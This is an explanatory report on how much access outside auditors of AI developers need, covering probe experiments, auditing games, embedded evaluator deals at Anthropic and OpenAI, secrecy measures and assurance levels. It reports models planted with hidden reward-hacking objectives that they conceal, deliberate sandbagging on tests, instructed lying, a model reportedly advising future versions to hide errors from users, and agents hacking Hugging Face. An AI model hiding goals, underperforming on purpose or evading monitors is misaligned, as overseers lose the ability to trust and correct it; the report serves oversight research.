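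Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They say its advantages are that the system's answers show how it would behave in practice, the same tests work on any kind of model, and the developer exposes less. They leave open when an auditor needs more access. Google went further in 2021, claiming while lobbying the EU over its AI Act that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

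### Access, data and compute measured together

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much auditors gain from deeper access by simulating them with small neural networks called probes. They trained each probe on one audit task, using examples with known answers. They varied how far into the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

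Neural networks process an input through a series of layers. The probes with the least access used only the model's final answer. Others also used its raw score or output probabilities, and then its internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

The probes' first task was to estimate unfairness. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that gave a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers. One of the numbers marked which of two groups a person belonged to. The probe had to estimate

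fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With a reasonably large probe, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

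The results were very different for manipulated answers, where a dishonest developer may return the model's response to an input other than the one the auditor sent. The researchers trained another 1,500 classifiers and scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to about 0.7, so even auditors who could see every layer made many mistakes. Adding queries beyond about 100 per classifier helped little.

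The lie-detection task used four large language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters (another word for weights), from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In the recorded conversations, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. One internal layer, the one nearest the output, added 0.13 to the score on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes up to 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 when they had the most conversations to learn from. The average scores show how data and access combined:

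| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Goyal and colleagues describe such trade-offs as an exchange rate, meaning how much more of one resource an auditor needs to get the same score with less of another. In lie detection, 30 times as many conversations almost made up for the missing layer, so a developer that refuses to share activations could offer many more queries instead. In the manipulation task, no number of queries made up for seeing only the final answer. Google's claim therefore looks roughly right for measuring a fairness gap and wrong for catching a developer that swaps its answers.

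Probe scores also differ between models. Given only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. A rule that set how much access auditors get by testing only Gemma would give auditors of Mistral's model too little.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, a model under pressure from a harmful request picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. There the probes for the Meta and Mistral models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data often made these scores slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned features of one kind of lie. Auditors rarely have labelled examples of the lies that matter most, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a detector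 would catch them.

The study is a simplified version of an audit. The classifiers were tiny, and the largest probe had 200,000 parameters. A probe processes fixed evidence once, whereas a human auditor can follow a hunch, fine-tune the model or ask an engineer what happened. The study measures compute by the size of the probe, but real auditors would use most of their computing power to run and attack the model. Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, and they did not test access to weights, training data or documents. The method is more useful than the numbers, and regulators could apply it to other audit questions before they set an access rule.

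### What auditing games have found

In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model, and others who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the automatic scorer that rates answers during training. The model learned about the errors from invented documents claiming, for example, that the scorer gave high marks to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places, and very low marks to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. The model learned to seek high scores and to hide that it was doing so.

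*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. This suggests that greater access helps, but the team that failed may have been less skilled or less lucky. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

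Later studies of the same objective help a little with this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the model using their activation translator. These agents found the root cause more often than agents without the translator, and could succeed without the training data. But the researchers build the translator from copies of the audited model, so an auditor using it would need much deeper access to the model in place of the data.

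Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the hidden objective in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting tricks that had sometimes exposed the objective in Anthropic's model almost never worked on the Llama model. They found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the Llama model exploited the scorer's supposed errors, but they were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the hidden objective.

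*AuditBench* is a larger test, and its results favour black-box methods. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests. Most of the models rarely confess when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate rose to between 52% and 58% when a second AI wrote batches of unusual prompts for it, such as prompts that supplied the opening words of the model's reply. Tools that read or changed activations helped less than these prompts. They raised success from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, and lowered it by almost 4 points on models with stronger training against confession.

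These results don't refute Casper and colleagues. The agents used many of the tools badly, and they never used one simple tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The most successful methods also need more than a normal chat window. The auditor must be able to write part of the model's reply or bypass the chat format, and a developer that offers "black-box access" may not allow either.

Audits of a model's answers work best when the model writes down its reasons. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), AI agents audited 163 models with planted biases. The agents' success without internal tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, auditors will need access to activations more often.

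Models that hide their abilities are even harder to audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested auditors on five specially prepared models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The other three were honest but had distracting habits such as double negatives. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours with the models' answers and activations and classified only one correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. With up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance.

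Fine-tuning on a single correct example from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It also improved some honest models, so the auditors couldn't tell which models had been sandbagging. This matters less if the auditor wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after fine-tuning is the relevant one either way.

This remedy has limits. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, and a model that hid its abilities in pursuit of its own goals might be harder to retrain. The AI Security Institute says that outside testers don't always get training access, and that perfect examples are hard to write for messy, open-ended tasks.

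All these flaws were planted, usually by brief extra training. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted flaws will help as much with flaws that arise naturally.

### What developers stand to lose

Developers object that deeper access exposes trade secrets and personal data and makes the model easier to copy. The risks depend on the kind of access. Someone with a copy of the weights has the whole product and can run it without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal the model's size and parts of its design. A detailed breakdown of training data would show competitors how the developer selects it. Training data and logs may contain personal information. An auditor who works for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

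However, ordinary query access already leaks information. Goyal and colleagues cite cases in which people used it to extract training data or to train a rival model on the answers. The risks of deeper access should therefore be compared with the risks a developer already accepts from its customers. Casper and colleagues add that employees may leak more than auditors would, since developers regularly recruit from one another. This is plausible when comparing one employee with one auditor, but auditors would add to the number of people who know the secrets. A developer can reduce the risk by letting auditors run calculations on the model but not copy it.

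Nobody can copy a model from interviews or from records such as meeting minutes, but both can embarrass the company or help someone sue it, which gives a developer another reason to refuse access.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. The lowest gives black-box access and basic information about training and safeguards, and might suit a minor update. The middle level adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and details of the developer's own tests, for models clearly more capable than their predecessors. The highest adds activations, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data, for when the release decision depends on the result. Unlike the AI Assurance Levels, these levels grade access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought companies could clearly provide the middle level, and they knew of no outside evaluator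 who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

They also treat time as a form of access. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week, which was too short to design new tests or make much use of extra documents. An auditor with deep access for five days may learn less than one with fine-tuning access for a month.

### The least access for each question

The table gives the least access that could plausibly answer each question. More access would usually make the answer more reliable.

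| Audit question | Least access | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model help when an ordinary user asks for something harmful? | Answers only | Phrasings the auditor didn't try |
| Does it treat two groups differently on average? | Answers only, with many queries | Test cases unlike the real users |
| Does a refusal come from the model or from a filter? | Answers with the filters off | A test version that differs from the product |
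| How likely is a rare harmful reply? | Output probabilities | Requests that the auditor didn't think of |
| Is the developer passing off other answers as the model's? | Output probabilities, and preferably activations | Activations that the developer has also faked |
| Did the model recognise the test without saying so? | Activations | Errors in the tools that interpret them |
| What could it do if someone removed its safety training? | Fine-tuning | Too few or poor training examples |
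| Why does it have this habit, and did somebody plant it? | Training data | A selective copy of the data |
| Did a fix remove the behaviour, or only hide it? | Checkpoints from before and after, with fine-tuning | Missing checkpoints |
| What has the model done inside the company? | Logs of internal use | Requests that never reached the log |
| Could requests bypass the monitor? | Source code | Code that differs from what the company runs |
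| Did managers know the test results when they approved the release? | Governance records | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Do staff follow the procedures in practice? | Staff interviews, checked against logs | Staff who fear for their jobs |

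## How outsiders are given access and secrets are protected

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for weeks or months, a practice called embedded evaluation. Both had promised this in September, when many people were alarmed that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had hacked the software company Hugging Face. Anthropic gave one evaluator, METR, access much like that of its own risk staff, while OpenAI gave four evaluators the access they need to answer particular questions.

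### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to CNA, it is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
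3. Evaluators in the top tier have access like an employee's, and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

METR is the only organization in the top tier so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged material such as lawyers' advice, or model architecture (the design of the neural network).

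METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in defined areas, which include customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted information. It has promised to describe the scope and limits of its access in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

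These rights are better than those METR had before, but much depends on how broadly Anthropic reads the redaction categories. On 5 November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic's AI development is speeding up, based on work there between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic had shown it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going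 faster.

McCandlish also said that this work began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluations. The October terms look stricter on Anthropic. But faster progress could easily come partly from a better architecture, which Anthropic could redact under the new terms too.

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and wider publication rights. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and check whether they behave as intended. CNA reported that all the partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

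Anthropic starts new evaluators on a low tier because they first have to learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. Until then, it reserves the right to approve their reports, as it told Reuters in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published by The Indian Express. This is understandable, since a new firm may misread what it sees or handle secrets badly. But Anthropic also decides who moves up, so an evaluator that hopes for wider rights has a reason to avoid annoying it. Publishing the conditions for moving up a tier would help.

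Team size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with what employees produce. Krell sells security services and offers no figures, but his argument seems right for an audit of the whole company. Six people could still check a few claims well, if they say which parts of the company they did not examine.

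### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it calls embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the assessors can access model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the researchers and engineers responsible.

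METR will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer didn't intend) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. It will be able to query checkpoints from that run and read records of what the model did in training and tests, along with what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Within the run, METR sets its own priorities and chooses its own experiments. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another test of the monitoring system, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

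Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training.

Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs to help find and fix problems. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it is advice to OpenAI rather than an audit.

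Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has the task most like an audit. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring out subversion.
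3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

For the first claim, Apollo can read training data, the model's written reasoning during training and the rewards it received, to look for cases where training rewarded deception. One reason to look is that OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

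For the second, Apollo can run its own tests on released and unreleased models. A clean result would be fairly weak evidence by itself, because models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, as Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI showed.

The third claim covers everything the models did inside the company, so the completeness problem applies again. Apollo will see the monitoring systems and what they flagged, but some activity may never have reached a monitor.

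The fourth claim supports the second and third. If a model could plan subversion without writing anything down, Apollo could learn much less from a record with no sign of subversion. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, so the earlier report could look more reassuring than it should.

OpenAI limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims and to specific models and periods. It may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The same applies when OpenAI asks Apollo to redact confidential information, which may include the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects the conclusion and readers' ability to assess it.

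OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched a monitor off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it establishes the fact independently, such as from logs, or if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, which the terms call an attestation. If Apollo can't establish the fact independently and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits the conclusions.

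Some rule like this is reasonable because staff can be mistaken or repeat gossip. But a financial auditor writes to a bank or a supplier to confirm something, whereas Apollo has to ask the company it is assessing.

### How the terms compare

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | No reported end date | Four months |
| Systems | Roughly what the company's risk teams use | Material relevant to the four claims |
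| Conversations | Staff encouraged to share, except on barred topics | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Choice of questions | METR, across risks, incidents and practices | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for the permitted reasons |
| Veto over findings | No, but redactions in defined areas | No, but redactions of confidential information, and limits on using staff statements |

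OpenAI's agreement with METR falls somewhere between these, since METR chooses its own questions but only within one training run.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more on 12 September, when he said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed shortly before the agreements, called this "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved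 contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be brought in before any substantive conversation.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company gives them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking key safety claims. Assessors can also ask to talk to staff who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

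Ahmad has a point about narrow scope. For a question such as whether training rewarded deception, the training data and rewards are more useful than a Slack account, and an outsider with access to every system but no defined claim to check could easily spend four months reading. But evaluators also look for problems that the company missed, and nobody can write those into an agreement in advance. Von Arx supports interviews because employees help evaluators "find your blind spots". Slack would probably help for the same reason, since engineers complain to one another about things they would never put in a report.

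Critics therefore seem right that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, although he thinks the choice of assessors is good and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to arrange the assessments. He also points out that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. OpenAI may be counting these four agreements as the outside assessment that the Accord requires, though the Accord covers more controls than the assessors will examine.

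### The other four signatories

Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX seem to have announced nothing comparable, although the Accord's deadline for hiring an outside auditor also applies to them.

Google and Meta have given outsiders some non-public information. They took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without authorisation. METR wrote that the process involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations. METR tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

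METR's website also lists Amazon, which didn't sign the Accord, as a past partner for such assessments, but it doesn't list Nvidia or SpaceX. These two signatories may therefore have less experience of outside assessment than the others, and only weeks to find an auditor.

### Ways of protecting secrets, and their costs

The companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Indian Express. They can respond with a series of measures, each limiting the evaluator a little more.

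Companies usually start with a **confidentiality agreement**. It can't prevent leaks, but it discourages them by giving the company grounds to sue. How much it limits auditors depends on how it defines "confidential". The Indian Express reports that some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If almost everything inside the company counts as confidential, this gives the company a veto over what evaluators publish. An agreement limits auditors less if it protects only a short list of categories and lets them say publicly that something has been left out.

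**Need-to-know groups** reduce the number of people who could leak. METR already does this by letting only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model generate or read its answers. But fewer colleagues can then spot a mistake, and someone who has seen a similar failure at another developer may never learn that it has happened again.

**Company-owned machines** keep files on devices and networks that the developer controls, which protects the developer if the evaluator's security is poor. But whoever manages a laptop can usually see which files its user opens. If a METR researcher on an Anthropic laptop repeatedly searches for one incident, Anthropic could learn the report's subject long before reading it. The contract could bar managers from looking at this activity unless the security team suspects a leak, but the evaluator would have difficulty checking that they comply.

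**Reading on site** prevents evaluators from taking the machine away, losing it or photographing the screen at home. In the pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This takes a lot of evaluators' time. Two people working full time for three weeks have about 240 hours between them, while Apollo's team will have close to 4,000. Evaluators may also have to work without their usual tools or help from colleagues elsewhere. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three outsiders worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the redaction summary reprinted by beSpacific (2026).

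**Company observers** can catch an evaluator who strays outside the agreed scope. OpenAI had people accompany both researchers during the pilot, and the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded teams. An escort in the corridors barely affects the evaluators' independence, but an observer in an interview reduces it a lot, because few engineers will criticise their manager in front of a colleague who may report it. Observers also learn what the evaluators are asking, so the company could tidy up its records before the evaluators see them.

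**Bars on working at a rival** stop people from carrying what they learned at one developer into another, even by accident. The measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is a mild restriction, but specialists are scarce. METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff, and it has agreed to send six people to Anthropic while it also assesses OpenAI. If the bar applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between the two companies. Applying it to individuals seems to give most of the protection, provided the teams don't share what they learn. A long bar after the work ends would protect more secrets but would also deter good people from taking the job.

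For material too sensitive to hand over, a developer can offer **automated summaries**. An AI system inside the company could read all the company's Slack messages and report how many mention a disabled monitor, without showing the evaluator any names or research plans. This protects customers and staff as well as trade secrets. But the evaluator has to rely on the company's own system, which may miss things, or which someone could instruct to miss them.

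The evaluator can reduce this problem by writing the instructions and testing the system with planted messages. If the evaluator adds 59 fake complaints about monitors, worded in different ways, and the system finds them all, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 5% of such messages. The test doesn't cover kinds of complaints the evaluator didn't think of, and it fails if the company knows which messages are fake.

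Developers can withhold the information an evaluator most needs, and architecture is the clearest example. Anthropic told its employees not to share architecture details with METR because of the high risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Those details are valuable to rivals, but some new designs might let models reason for longer while writing down less of the reasoning that people rely on to monitor them. An evaluator who can't see the design could still measure how well the model solves hard problems without writing out its reasoning. That would show how much the model can do unseen, though not whether the next design will let models do more.

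### How well evaluators keep secrets

Developers can worry about leaks even when they trust the individuals involved, because evaluators hold valuable information and have smaller security teams than the companies they assess.

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. It labels documents and Slack channels with their level, so staff don't have to remember it. The most restricted information includes what unreleased models can do, when METR is testing them and who made them. Staff refer to each of these models by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company is involved.

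New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries visible on room-booking screens, or bets on public prediction markets about things they have inside knowledge of. Saying that METR has no access to a model can also leak information, because it can help people work out by elimination which models METR does have access to.

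METR also tells its staff not to comment on developers using non-public information. They may discuss specific public facts, such as a missing part of a company's safety policy, but not make sweeping comparisons between companies' models. This protects developers and makes them more willing to give METR access. However, some of the best-informed people outside the companies therefore cannot publicly share part of what they know unless it appears in an official report.

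On 31 August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents, which it regards as near misses.

The first began in March. A researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a METR key, a code that lets software use a developer's models. AI had written much of the server's software, and a flaw in that software silently switched off the login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key, and used it for three weeks on publicly available models, spending credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and often produce odd errors. It also had no spending limit, since the developer had provided the credits for free.

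In early May someone warned METR that hackers, apparently after money, were targeting it and might be looking for access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. METR shut down nearly all its public services. A few days later it restored a web page for reading test transcripts without noticing that a bug in it exposed unpublished data. The page's database should have contained nothing sensitive, but some results from sensitive models had ended up there by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the page in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read any non-public data.

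METR and its security consultants concluded that nobody had accessed sensitive information in either incident. The key stolen in March gave access only to public models because METR kept sensitive work separate. That separation failed in May, when sensitive data got into the wrong database, and METR avoided harm partly by luck.

METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public web services onto separate systems and added spending alerts where it can. It also has a SOC 2 report, but only a Type 1, which doesn't show that the controls work over time. A developer could reasonably ask an evaluator for a Type 2 report before sharing its most sensitive data. A small evaluator that can't afford one could work on the developer's machines instead.

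### The OpenAI dismissals

The protective measures also affect employees, who need to know what they may tell an evaluator. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The company and the researchers agree on some of the facts but disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

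In September OpenAI's security staff had called in the three, along with others, and asked to see their phones. The company was looking for the source of an article in The Information that described a technique in its Astra model. According to the Hindustan Times, Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of passing on the information. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation and has since hired him. The security staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. Greenblatt denies being the source.

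Korbak said he was told he had lost OpenAI's trust over how he communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets. He says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed confidential details first.

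OpenAI told Wang the reason was her repeated access to an executive's email. Wang said the access dated from earlier work, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

OpenAI said its investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their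 work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it means. It may have a legitimate reason to keep that private. Disappearing messages do make a leak harder to rule out, but Korbak replies that they are basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

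The dismissals do much the same damage to audits whichever account is true, because staff who don't know what got their colleagues dismissed are safest avoiding outside evaluators altogether. Korbak said that former colleagues had told the three they were now afraid to talk to third parties. In their open letter, the three wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues "afraid to speak", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

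Such rules could list the barred topics and approved channels, and guarantee a written reason for any dismissal connected with an evaluation. METR proposed on 14 October that developers also allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic's instruction to share everything outside a few categories is probably easier for an employee to follow than a list of approved people, because everyone then knows what they can say.

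OpenAI's rule on staff statements creates a further risk for staff who do talk. If Apollo hears from one of five approved engineers that a monitor was off for a weekend and asks OpenAI to confirm it, OpenAI can narrow the source to those five. Apollo could protect the engineer by checking the logs first, or by asking OpenAI to confirm the status of every monitor on every weekend that month.

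## How auditors can check that the evidence is true and complete

An engineer's remark that a monitor was off for a weekend is worth little until the auditor checks it against the logs, and the logs are worth little if somebody at the company could have edited them. With any evidence that comes from a developer, the auditor has three questions to answer:

- Is the model that the auditor tested the one the company runs?
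- Are the records genuine?
- Is anything missing?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A developer could provide the right model and an unaltered log, but the log could omit a research group that bypasses the monitor. The developer could also provide a log that covers everybody but that a manager has rewritten.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

How closely auditors should check the evidence depends partly on how dishonest they think the developer might be. Brundage and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures are their rough estimates.

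| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; written statements; a few interviews | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records, decision records, interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
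| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs everywhere, sample chips to take apart and unannounced inspections | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

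A developer might claim that its monitor covers all internal use when a million requests from one research group bypass it. At AAL-1, the auditor would probably read a written statement that coverage is complete and accept it. Such an audit can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not a gap between a company's documents and its practice. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare sampled logs with usage counts and interview the research group. The auditor could well find the gap if it came from carelessness, but would probably miss it if managers had also doctored the usage counts. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch the counts for years and could look into any team, so hiding the gap would take tampering with the monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties. AAL-4 aims to detect even such tampering and collusion.

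Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They model AAL-4 on arms-control treaty verification and think a US-China agreement on AI safety might need it.

In January 2026 they called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Proving that the evidence is complete is probably the hardest part, because very small acts can matter a lot. One employee can disable a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and it is hard to prove that nobody did. Auditors would also need automatic alerts when a change invalidates an old finding. The information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to keep secret.

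None of the arrangements that developers announced in autumn 2026 reaches AAL-3. Apollo's four months at OpenAI look like AAL-2 applied to four claims. METR's work at Anthropic has no reported end date, which is closer to AAL-3. But Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models, and at AAL-3 the auditor can see everything.

### Fingerprints and tamper-evident logs

A hash is a short string, typically 256 bits long, calculated from a file of any size. Changing one digit in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights. An auditor who later calculates the same hash from the file they are testing knows it is the same model.

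Hashing takes little compute. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to speed it up for very large files by splitting them into chunks, hashing the chunks in parallel on the AI chips, and then hashing the list of results.

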